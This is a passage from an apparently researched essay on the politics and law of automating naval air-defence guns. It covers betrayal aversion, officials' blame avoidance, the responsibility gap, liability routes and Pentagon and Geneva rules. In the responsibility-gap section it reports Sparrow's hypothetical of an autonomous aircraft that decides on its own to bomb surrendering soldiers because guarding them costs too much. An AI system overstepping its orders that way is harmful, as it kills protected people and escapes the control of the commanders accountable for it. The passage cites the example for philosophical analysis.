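This kind of aversion would favour the gun if people think of its malfunction as bad luck and of a crew's mistake as something a person did to them. But it is weak evidence for automation, because the second player in these games betrays someone on purpose to make money, while a sailor who misreads a radar screen gains nothing by it. The self-driving car studies compared a machine with a person directly, and most participants demanded more of the machine.

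### Sunstein against Koehler and Gershoff

Sunstein regards the airbag choice as a mistake because it raises people's own chance of dying. In his view, people follow a simple moral rule that one should punish betrayals of trust and never reward them. The rule usually works well. A family robbed by its babysitter loses more than a family robbed by a burglar, because it will find it harder to trust the next babysitter. But an airbag is a product, and Sunstein argues that people should judge it by whether it lowers their total risk.

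Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, reply that total risk leaves out some of the harm. An airbag that kills a driver can make the victim's family and friends distrust car makers and government safety agencies, and feel less safe in general. In their 2003 research, bad feelings about an exploding airbag were linked to a sense that the social order was breaking down. They grant that it would be unreasonable to avoid betrayal whatever the sacrifice, but think a person may reasonably sacrifice something to avoid it.

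Sunstein gave two answers. First, car buyers would have to be remarkably altruistic to risk their own lives to protect other people's trust in car makers, and he doubted that participants had reasoned this way. Second, the defence is circular. An airbag death damages trust only because people are averse to betrayal, so the damage cannot justify the aversion.

Both answers are weaker when an official is choosing. Officials are supposed to consider effects on other people, so doing so takes no unusual altruism. They also have to account for how people actually react. If a ship's gun shot down a friendly aircraft, other pilots might refuse to fly near the ship, which would leave it less well protected even if their fear were exaggerated.

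The number of extra deaths is a bigger problem for Koehler and Gershoff. Their 2011 article defends accepting a "small increased risk of death" to avoid betrayal, but 99 more people die per 10,000 serious accidents in the first car than in the second. To justify choosing the first car, the damage to trust from a single airbag death would have to be as bad as 99 further deaths. That is hard to believe, particularly since people also lose trust in a protector that fails to protect them. For example, a navy that lets a missile kill its sailors may find it harder to recruit.

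### From a driver's airbag to a ship's gun

None of these experiments put the choice to military officials. They also differ from a captain's decision in who bears the risk. An airbag protects and endangers the same driver, while a ship's gun protects the crew and mostly endangers other people. Passengers on a foreign airliner never relied on the gun for their safety, so if it killed them, their families would have good reason to be angry but would probably not feel betrayed by a protector.

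The airbag is a better model for a gun that hits a friendly aircraft, or for an air-defence battery that guards a city and kills some of its residents. Betrayal aversion should therefore weigh more heavily against automating a city's defence than against automating a gun on the open ocean, even if both wrongly kill the same number of people. The effect could be stronger if officials had promised residents that the battery would keep them safe. Shariff and colleagues similarly argue that advertising self-driving cars as safe may make each fatal crash feel more like a betrayal.

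The danger is also different, because the first car's drivers died in accidents, while a missile comes from an enemy who means to kill the crew. People may hate that more than they hate a road accident. If so, the gap between how they judge deaths caused by the defence and deaths caused by the danger would be narrower for a ship's gun than for an airbag, and the case against automatic mode would be weaker.

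## What do officials expect to be blamed for?

The public's feelings about acts, omissions and betrayal influence the decision to automate a ship's gun mainly by affecting the careers of the people who set the policy. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", a tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains.

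Sailors who die in an attack are a loss too, so negativity bias doesn't automatically favour leaving the gun on standby. But the official can't count on gratitude from sailors who survived because the gun fired in time, since they will probably never know that it saved them.

Even well-meaning officials have to think about blame. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, quote Weaver's warning that those who fail to avoid it "are likely to find themselves unemployed", and so unable to pursue their other aims. They add that officials respond to the threat of blame they perceive, which may differ from the real one. A captain who fears an outcry over a wrongful shot will keep the gun on standby even if that fear is exaggerated.

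### Presentation, agency and policy

Hood (2007), in *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?*, identified three common types of blame-avoidance strategy, which he developed further in a 2011 book. Presentational strategies shape how people see a loss. Agency strategies shift responsibility to somebody else. Policy strategies change rules and routines so that the official can be blamed for less. An official could use any of them to avoid blame for either loss.

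| Strategy | Against blame for an own-system failure | Against blame for an enemy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Call the shot a malfunction and announce an inquiry | Stress the enemy's treachery and the short warning |
| Agency | Have outside experts certify the gun | Leave the gun's setting to each captain |
| Policy | Keep the gun on standby unless a superior orders otherwise | Make automatic mode compulsory whenever the alert level is high |

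Hinterleitner and Sager give examples from civilian government. Officials who decide on early parole for potentially dangerous criminals often use an agency strategy, relying on expert commissions to back them up. Legislators use a policy strategy when they index benefits to inflation, because the benefits then rise without anyone deciding. Tying the gun's mode to the alert level would work in much the same way. If the gun destroyed an airliner during a high alert, or a missile got through during a low one, the captain could say that the rule had set the mode.

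Officials need formal authority to set up agency and policy strategies, and they must do so before anything goes wrong. A minister can rewrite the rules for a whole fleet, but a captain who fears blame can do little except choose the setting less likely to get them blamed and ask for written orders.

Shifting responsibility may also work only for a while. According to a summary of Wegrich and Bach's research by the Hertie School, a Berlin university, the public turns its attention to politicians only gradually. Politicians respond by passing responsibility to others, but complex delegation limits how well this works, and the effect fades over time. A long chain of approvals might therefore protect a minister better in the week after a wrongful shot than a year later.

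### From a death to a blamed official

A death harms an official's career only if people learn of it and connect it to something the official decided. They will probably react more strongly if they can name the victims, and the official must still be in post to suffer much from it. Each of these conditions can make either loss worse for the official.

A sunken warship or a destroyed airliner is impossible to hide. In smaller incidents, an enemy usually publicises a successful attack, but a navy whose gun hits a fishing boat at night may be able to keep quiet about it.

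A wrongful shot is usually easier to trace to a decision than an attack that gets through, since nobody can be certain that a different setting would have stopped the missile. Critics have a much stronger case if the captain had received a warning and the gun was still on standby.

Both losses have identifiable victims, but voters don't always know who they are. Dead sailors have relatives at home who can vote and give interviews. The relatives of passengers killed on a foreign airliner may be unable to vote or get a hearing in the country that shot it down, although their own government may take up their case.

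An official's time in post affects which loss they expect to be blamed for if the two losses tend to come at different times. Suppose a navy installs a new gun whose faults appear mostly in the first two years, while an attack is equally likely in any year of the next twenty. An official on a three-year posting would face most of the blame for the gun's mistakes but little for a missed attack. If intelligence suggests an attack within weeks, both losses could happen during the posting, and the official could be blamed for either.

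To see how much this could matter, suppose a death's blame weight is the product of four numbers between 0 and 1. All the figures below are invented. The number for named victims is the strength of the public's reaction as a fraction of what it would be if everybody knew who died.

| Loss | People learn of it | They trace it to the official | Named victims | Official still in post | Blame weight |
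|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiet year** | | | | | |
| Missile gets through | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| New gun hits a domestic airliner | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| **After a warning** | | | | | |
| Missile gets through | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Gun hits a foreign fishing boat | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

In the quiet year, a death from the gun brings three times as much blame as a death from the missile, so *r* is 3. The official would refuse the gun in the earlier worked example, even though it prevents two deaths for each one it causes. After the warning, *r* is one third, and the official would switch on a gun that killed nearly three people for each one it saved.

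The numbers aren't independent, so multiplying them could understate the gap between the two weights. Relatives of named victims campaign for inquiries, and inquiries trace losses to decisions.

### Accountability for a new drug

Experiments suggest that people become more cautious about a change when they expect to answer for it. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked participants whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. Participants were especially unwilling to accept a risk of side effects when the drug was not yet on sale and when they felt accountable for the decision. If a new drug posed a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also more likely to delay the decision or pass it to somebody else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill.

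The accountable participants were not careless. They thought about the problem in more complex ways and hesitated anyway. A navy that orders its captains to justify their choice of setting might therefore get longer memos and the same number of guns on standby. (It might do better to hold them to account for how they decided, not for what happened afterwards.)

Tetlock and Boettger suggest that two causes reinforce each other. People give extra weight to losses, and accountable people also fear blame from identifiable groups who would lose from a change. The default also matters, because participants were less troubled by the risks of a drug already on sale. A navy that already runs its guns in automatic mode may therefore tolerate wrongful shots that would have stopped it from adopting that mode.

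### How often do officials decide defensively?

Many public officials admit to protecting themselves at their organisation's expense. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration for *C. Y. A.* They called a decision defensive if the manager passed over the best option for the organisation in order to protect themselves. On average, managers said 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. About 80% reported at least one such decision, and 17% said at least half of theirs were defensive.

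The true figures may be higher, since people tend to under-report this kind of thing. Managers also had to forward the invitation to their subordinates, and those who expected embarrassing answers may not have.

About 35% of the managers' examples involved avoiding a conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% involved giving in to superiors. One manager kept a harmful senior colleague on the team to avoid a confrontation, and parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Few managers saw legal consequences as an important reason. About a third of the sample worked under the direct influence of elected politicians, and they made no more defensive decisions than the rest. Naval officers may likewise fear blame from their superiors more than from courts or newspapers.

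Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their team treated failures as something to learn from (the correlation was −0.31), but a survey can't show that the team's attitude was the cause. A later experiment in *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence. The 315 managers who were given scenarios decided more defensively when both the team felt like an unsafe place to admit mistakes and the leader did not seem authentic.

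Defensive officials do not necessarily prefer standby. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer note that a defensive decision can also be reckless, as when fund managers before the 2008 financial crisis bought assets they thought were overvalued because everyone else was buying them. If every other ship in the fleet has its gun on automatic, a captain may switch it on for the same reason, even in a strait that many airliners fly over.

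### Few votes for prevention

Automating a defence is a kind of prevention, and voters seem to give politicians little credit for prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect.

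Healy and Malhotra nevertheless estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages over past projects, and the next dollar would probably have prevented less. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

Voters may give politicians little credit for disaster preparations because they can't observe how bad a disaster would have been without the preparations, or because the benefit may arrive after the politician who paid for it has left office. Both explanations also apply to an automatic gun. A minister who equips a fleet with better automatic defences takes on the risk of wrongful shots immediately and may never get any thanks for the missiles those defences stop.

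Officials seem to spend money where critics have attacked them. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that the government's growing focus on relief was partly a response to criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Critics had concentrated on failures to help victims afterwards.

An attack can change priorities again. Federal preparedness spending on hurricanes, floods and earthquakes fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to a shift towards terrorism. Spending rose from $1.75 to $3.55 per person when grants to fire departments are included, most of which were related to terrorism. Similarly, a navy that has just lost a ship to a missile may get money and support for automatic defences that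 it could not get the year before.

Officials might also win support in advance by explaining what the defences do. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research which found that voters opposed preparedness spending because they lacked information or had misconceptions about its advantages over relief, not because they lacked personal experience with disasters.

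### Advisers who can take the blame

Following advice is another way to limit blame, if the adviser can take some of it. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested this in *Managerial advice-taking* with 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Each manager played the head of a business unit that makes walking frames and received a sales forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI system. The forecast was deliberately bad, so managers had to change it to be accurate.

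Managers had to write a justification for the board if their final forecast missed by more than 10%. But some learned that they would be exempt, however large the error, if they did not change the adviser's forecast. That gave them a reason to accept a forecast they might otherwise have corrected.

| Adviser | Average change to the forecast, no exemption | Average change to the forecast, exemption for leaving it alone |
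|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI system | 5.18% | 5.99% |

Managers made much smaller changes when they could blame the human expert for the advice, and their average error rose from 16.98% to 18.40%. When they could blame the AI system, they made slightly larger changes and their error stayed the same. The evidence for a difference between the two advisers is only suggestive (*p* = 0.059), and just 23 managers had a human adviser they could blame.

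When managers could blame the AI system, those who felt comfortable interacting with it changed its forecast by 4.48% on average, and the others by 6.85%. Officials might find it easier to blame a modern chatbot that can explain itself and answer questions than the specialised forecasting system used in the experiment.

If military officials behave like these managers, a computer's recommendation protects them from blame less than a staff officer's does, which is a reason not to automate. But Wenzelburger, in *Blame Avoidance Strategies and the Use of Algorithms in Public Policy*, concluded from documents and interviews that decision makers in the courts of Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, liked their software partly because it reduced their uncertainty and partly because it helped them avoid blame for decisions that might harm the public. They use the software, a program called COMPAS, to assess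 the risk posed by offenders before and after trial.

The difference may be because the county had made COMPAS part of its official procedure, so someone who follows the software's assessment can blame the county's policy as well as the software. Similarly, a captain can blame the navy's policy if it requires automatic mode, but can blame only the machine after choosing that mode independently.

### A subordinate in front of the cameras

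Senior officials can also let a subordinate take the criticism. *The Face of the Problem* (2021), by Croco, McDonald and Turitto, describes two survey experiments on whether this works. In one, people read that Donald Trump had falsely claimed he could not end the separation of migrant families at the Mexican border. They disapproved of his dishonesty, but not when the news story was mainly about his homeland security secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen. In the other, a fictional mayor escaped part of the criticism when the city manager told the lie.

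These experiments were about lies, but politicians try the same thing after security failures. The LSE EUROPP blog's *Principals, agents, and passing the buck* (2021) links to reports that Dominic Raab, then the British foreign secretary, blamed the intelligence services for failings in the evacuation from Afghanistan. Blaming them may not have helped him much, since he lost that post in a reshuffle about two weeks later.

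Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found in survey experiments that elected executives who claimed blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. A minister who refuses to automate for fear of blame may therefore be overestimating how much support they would lose by admitting a mistake.

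If a subordinate protects a minister equally well from blame for both losses, *r* doesn't change, because both weights fall by the same proportion. But the protection may be uneven. The minister can blame a wrongful shot on the captain who switched on the gun, but can't blame a captain if an attack succeeds because the ministry never bought an automatic defence. Ministers who expect to blame captains therefore have some reason to favour automation, and captains who expect to be blamed have some reason to resist it.

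### When an attack makes a leader popular

Enemy losses may not always bring blame, since some leaders become more popular after an attack, an effect political scientists call a rally round the flag. In Gallup's polls, approval of George W. Bush rose from 51% just before 11 September 2001 to 90% about two weeks later. A leader who expects a rally will give enemy losses a smaller blame weight, which raises *r* and makes automation less attractive. If the leader expected to gain support overall from an attack, fear of blame would give them no reason to automate.

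But leaders would be unwise to count on a rally. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The Spanish government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, but investigators soon found links to Islamist militants. The governing party lost a general election three days after the bombing. Healy and Malhotra also cite two studies which found that military deaths hurt incumbents' chances of re-election.

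A rally also does little to protect the officials whose job was to see the attack coming. The admiral and the general in charge of defending Hawaii lost their commands within about ten days of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, while Franklin Roosevelt won re-election in 1944. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, an official inquiry called for the removal of the army's chief of staff and the head of military intelligence, but cleared the prime minister, Golda Meir, of direct responsibility. Her party had won the December 1973 election with fewer seats than before, but public anger continued, and she announced her resignation days after the inquiry reported in April 1974.

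A head of government and a captain may disagree about whether to set a gun to automatic or standby, even if they agree on how many people each setting would kill. A leader who expects public support to rise after an attack has more to fear from the gun shooting down an airliner than from a missile attack, and so has a reason to keep it on standby. The captain can expect no such rise in support, and may prefer automatic mode if a missile attack is likely.

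## Who answers when an autonomous defence makes a mistake?

Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that anyone can fairly or legally be held to account when an autonomous system chooses a target and does harm. They describe this as an accountability gap, which philosophers often call a "responsibility gap". An official who fears blame for a wrongful shot by a machine assumes that somebody will have to answer for it. If the gap is real, the official may be safer from blame letting a machine make a mistake than letting an enemy attack succeed.

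### How the gap is supposed to arise

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) assumed that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The maker of an ordinary machine can usually do this, or can tell the operator how to. But a machine that keeps learning after delivery changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings, and its programmers gradually lose control of it. Matthias concluded that societies must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility won't cover all the harm these machines do.

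Robert Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an aircraft flown by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considered three candidates for responsibility and rejected each:

- The programmers could not foresee what a machine that makes its own choices would do, and they may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong target.
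- The commander ordered the mission but did not control the choice of target. The more autonomous the machine, the less fair it is to blame the commander.
- The machine made the choice, but nobody can punish it, because it can't suffer.

Sparrow added the moral premise that an army may kill in war only if somebody can justly answer for the deaths. Since nobody can answer for deaths caused by such weapons, he concluded that using them would be unethical. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control them fully but are too immature to bear full responsibility.

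The argument does not fit the guns on today's warships well. A Phalanx follows fixed rules about things like an object's speed and course, so its engineers can predict fairly well what it will fire at. The argument fits much better with software that has learned from data how to tell a missile from an airliner, because its makers may be unable to explain a particular mistake even afterwards.

### Which premise is wrong?

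Michael Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects the idea of a machine that makes real decisions but bears no responsibility for them. If the machine is not an agent, its "choices" come from the people who designed and built it, and we should divide responsibility among them as we would for a badly designed institution. If it is an agent, it can be held responsible itself. Almost nobody thinks a present-day naval gun is an agent, so on this view people are responsible for its mistakes.

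Others reject the claim about the commander. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that commanders can control whether a weapon inflicts harm even if they don't choose each target. A captain decides whether to turn the gun on, where to sail and when to turn it off. Alex Leveringhaus (2016), in *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons*, places responsibility on people who impose a risk by deploying the weapon. If they knowingly deploy an unreliable system, they can't excuse themselves by saying they didn't expect the particular mistake it made.

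That reply is stronger against senior officials than against captains. The gun in the earlier worked example kills the wrong people on 1 patrol in 500. A captain who makes ten patrols has about a 2% chance of a wrongful shooting. A minister who orders automatic mode for 50 such ships, each making ten patrols, has about a 63% chance of at least one (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰). The captain can reasonably hope to avoid one, but the minister should expect one, even without knowing which ship will be involved.

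In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller dispute Sparrow's moral premise. They argue that it can be acceptable for nobody to be to blame for a death, provided the weapon distributes risk fairly and meets a proper standard of reliability. Governments would then have a duty to regulate how companies design and make such weapons.

People think about many engineering failures this way, but the approach is hard to apply to rare ones. Suppose a regulator permits one wrongful shooting per 500 patrols. A gun that met the standard exactly would still have about an 18% chance of at least one in its first 100 patrols, so a single destroyed airliner wouldn't prove anybody had broken the rules. Two in the first 100 patrols would be much more suspicious, since the chance of that is below 2%, but that evidence would come only after a second group of people had been killed.

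None of these critics shows that a court would convict anyone. A person can be morally responsible for taking a risk without committing a crime.

### Intent, knowledge and subordinates

International criminal law mostly concerns people who meant to do wrong, and the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. A captain who sets a gun to automatic to stop missiles does not intend to attack an airliner. The captain may know that there is a 1-in-500 chance of such an accident, but that falls far short of what the statute requires, which is awareness that the result will occur in the ordinary course of events.

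Some courts have not required intent. In the *Galić* case in 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated recklessness as sufficient for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians. A captain who kept automatic mode on under a busy air route after several near misses might meet that test, but one who followed procedures would not.

Command responsibility lets courts convict a superior for crimes committed by subordinates if the superior had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that this doctrine does not work for autonomous weapons. A machine has no criminal intent, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. The commander may also be unable to predict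 the machine's mistake in time to prevent it, and cannot punish the machine afterwards.

*Mind the Gap* accepts that an operator who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to kill civilians would be guilty of a crime. It focuses on the much more common situation in which nobody intended the harm. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban on these weapons, and the report presents the accountability gap as a reason for one. But many lawyers who oppose a ban also accept that criminal law would rarely apply.

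It may be hard to say how far a commander's approval extends. Just Security describes a commander who sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, so the drones hunt for them one by one and break the law of war in the process. It is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. The same question arises if a captain switches on a ship's gun for an expected attack and it fires at something else an hour later.

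### Suing the navy

Under the Hague Convention of 1907 and the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), a state is responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces. It may owe compensation if those members violate the rules, even if no individual is found guilty. But there must usually be a violation, and the law of war allows for honest mistakes. If the captain took all feasible precautions and reasonably believed that the gun would hit only missiles, the state may have broken no rule even though the gun killed a planeload of civilians.

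The victims' families could try a civil suit instead, but in the United States they would face several legal barriers. The government is immune from claims arising from wartime combat, claims arising in foreign countries and claims over many policy decisions. Manufacturers have a defence if they built the weapon to the government's specifications. *Mind the Gap* adds that foreign victims may struggle to pay for a lawsuit in a distant country, or to prove a defect in a complex machine.

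American courts have already considered a similar case. In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relying on the exception for combat. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, without admitting legal liability.

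The crew of the Vincennes, not a computer, decided to fire, so the immunity covers human mistakes as well as machine mistakes. This gives an official little reason to prefer one over the other. Criminal law distinguishes more between the two, because a court can at least ask what a sailor who pressed the button knew and intended.

### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, agrees that often nobody will be criminally liable, but she argues that other forms of accountability are possible. In *War Torts* (2016), she compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which injured many people unintentionally and encouraged the development of modern tort law (the law under which people sue for harm). She proposes a similar kind of liability for war, under which states would be liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even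 if no individual had acted with criminal intent.

Crootof's second article with the same title (2022) goes further and proposes that states should pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the act was lawful. Victims would only need to show that the state's forces had caused the harm, not that a captain was careless or the software was defective.

*Mind the Gap* considered compensation without fault and found it inadequate, because money can help victims without condemning anyone or deterring the next mistake. The worry about deterrence seems reasonable given the amounts involved. The payment to the Iranian families averaged about $250,000 for each person killed. At that rate, 20 deaths would cost a state about $5 million, which is small beside the cost of a warship and would probably worry a minister less than the bad publicity.

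War torts would still make the deaths harder to ignore, since each payment would put them on record. The scheme would also treat a crew's mistake the same as a machine's. It would discourage automation only if the machine harmed more civilians than the crew would have, which is the comparison officials should make anyway. But no payment would be due when an enemy missile killed the ship's own crew, so the scheme would give failures of the ship's own system more weight relative to losses caused by the enemy.

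### Blaming the nearest person

Another worry is that the wrong person will answer for the mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, protecting the system's reputation and its makers. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

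One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated only that the valve had received a signal to close, so operators thought it was shut. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, suddenly returning control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. In both cases, public accounts focused on human error, although the design of the system had made the error more likely.

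Sometimes the operator deserves part of the blame, as the safety driver did when a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also found that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and that Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while the car drove itself. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable and charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

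A sailor who supervises an automatic gun is even less able to prevent a mistake, because he or she may have only a few seconds to notice it, understand it and act. An inquiry could easily conclude that the sailor "failed to intervene".

Anyone who expects this treatment has a reason to keep the gun out of automatic mode. A minister who wants someone else to blame can blame the human supervisor, as they could the captain. Human supervision can therefore protect the minister from blame without making automation much safer for airline passengers.

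### When the missile gets through

When a missile kills sailors on a ship whose gun was on standby, it is clear whom to charge. Under US Navy Regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship is "absolute", apart from limited exceptions. The officer can delegate tasks to the crew but remains responsible for how they do them.

American military law also punishes neglect, even when no harm was intended. A captain who neglects to defend the ship could be charged with dereliction of duty or hazarding a vessel. In the presence of an enemy, neglect that endangers the ship can amount to misbehaviour before the enemy, which carries a maximum penalty of death. Inquiries don't always lead to charges, and a navy may end the captain's career instead.

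Dereliction of duty can also apply to a wrongful shot. The case would be simple if the captain had ignored orders to keep the gun on standby near airliners. It is much weaker if the captain followed the approved procedure and the software made an error nobody had seen before, because it is unclear which duty the captain failed to perform.

| Legal route | Gun on automatic destroys an airliner | Missile hits a ship with its gun on standby |
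|---|---|---|
| International criminal law | Rarely applies without intent or knowledge | Does not punish a failure to defend one's own ship |
| Military discipline | Possible, but the captain may have broken no clear duty | Neglect of the duty to defend the ship is enough |
| Claims against states | Depend on a violation of the law of war | Lie against the attacker, if the attack was unlawful |
| Civil suits against the defender | Mostly barred in the United States | Mostly barred in the United States, sometimes possible in Britain |

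Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), American service members have generally been unable to sue their government for service-related injuries. British law is less strict. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court allowed families of soldiers killed in Iraq to pursue claims about poor equipment. Some families argued that the ministry should have supplied technology to help tank crews recognise friendly vehicles. A British ministry that failed to buy a faster missile defence might face similar claims, though courts remain reluctant to second-guess decisions made in battle or about high-level policy.

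The law generally makes it easier to blame a captain for a loss to enemy attack than for a failure of the ship's own defence system, and this favours using automatic mode.

### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon's rules partly close the gap. The most recent version of Directive 3000.09 that appears to be public, which took effect in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, under which personnel remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use it.

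These rules put responsibility on the person who switches on the gun, as Himmelreich and Leveringhaus would want, but leave unclear how far that responsibility extends. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that "human judgment" means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then operate without manual control. A captain could meet this requirement by sensibly deciding to switch on the gun, so a wrongful shot would not in itself show that the captain had done anything wrong.

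Some of the directive's rules could help an inquiry find the right person. Consoles must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data sources. If a sailor misread a confusing display, investigators could use these requirements to trace the fault to the designers, and the sailor would take less of the blame.

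But the exemption for defensive weapons, mentioned earlier, has an awkward effect. Putting a sailor at the console removes the requirement for the Pentagon's most senior officials to approve a ship's gun personally, while adding a junior person whom they could blame. (The department should still document why a weapon is exempt.)

The Pentagon can also waive the senior review for other weapons "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called for limits on these waivers and for more transparent reviews. The Pentagon declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) how the process applied to any specific weapon. Outsiders who don't know whether a weapon was reviewed will find it difficult to blame whoever approved or exempted it.

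The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update mentioned earlier, also requires a yearly review of the directive. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Frequent revisions could make it harder to work out who is at fault, because a gun approved under one version might fire under another.

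The memorandum also makes commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans. These obligations do not cover wrongful shots, so a captain whose gun destroyed a foreign airliner would learn little from the clause about what consequences to expect.

Congress has considered more detailed rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate committee's draft that would require weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Weapons would have to record the data and logic used to select targets, and the Pentagon would keep a repository of failures and near misses. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon's discretion.

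The records would probably do more to close the gap than the phrase about responsibility. A log might show whether the gun misread the aircraft's speed, someone entered the wrong settings, or the operator ignored a warning. A history of near misses could show that an official had good reason to expect the next mistake. But the log could expose a captain to more blame than a minister if it recorded every action on the ship and none of the meetings where officials chose the policy.

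Rules also need staff to apply them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on an audit by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog. The audit found that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026. Two months later, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

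### The agreement in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with who answers for an autonomous weapon. In 2019, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, endorsed principles on autonomous weapons. One was that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles are not binding, and they don't specify which humans are responsible.

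On November 21, 2026, the convention's members agreed in Geneva to hold further talks, aiming to develop international rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising a Guardian account, says the members agreed to a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Because the text requires consensus, any of the convention's 128 parties can block it.

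The agreement changes nothing for an official who must choose a gun's setting now. A future text could narrow the gap if it required states to name the person responsible for each deployment, keep records and compensate victims. It could also shift more blame onto people with little control if it required a human supervisor without requiring that the supervisor have enough time and information to stop a mistake.

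### Is automation safer for the official who orders it?

A minister who orders automatic mode is unlikely to face criminal charges for an unforeseen wrongful shot, and can blame the captain, the operator or the manufacturer. But the minister is also unlikely to face charges if a missile hits a ship that lacked an automatic gun, so this gap in legal responsibility probably gives the minister less of an advantage than it first seems to.

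Captains gain more from the gap in law, because they can face charges of neglect if a missile gets through. They also have more to fear from blame outside the courts. A navy can remove a captain from command after a wrongful shot without proving a crime, and the captain is a convenient person to blame for the system's mistake. The German managers in the earlier survey seldom gave legal consequences as a reason for defensive decisions. If captains are similar, their superiors' reactions will affect their choices more than the legal gap will.

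The blame-weight rule helps to show the gap's effect. Suppose each blame weight has a legal part and a part for damage to the official's career and reputation. Because of the gap, the weight for the wrongful shot has no legal part. The numbers below are invented.

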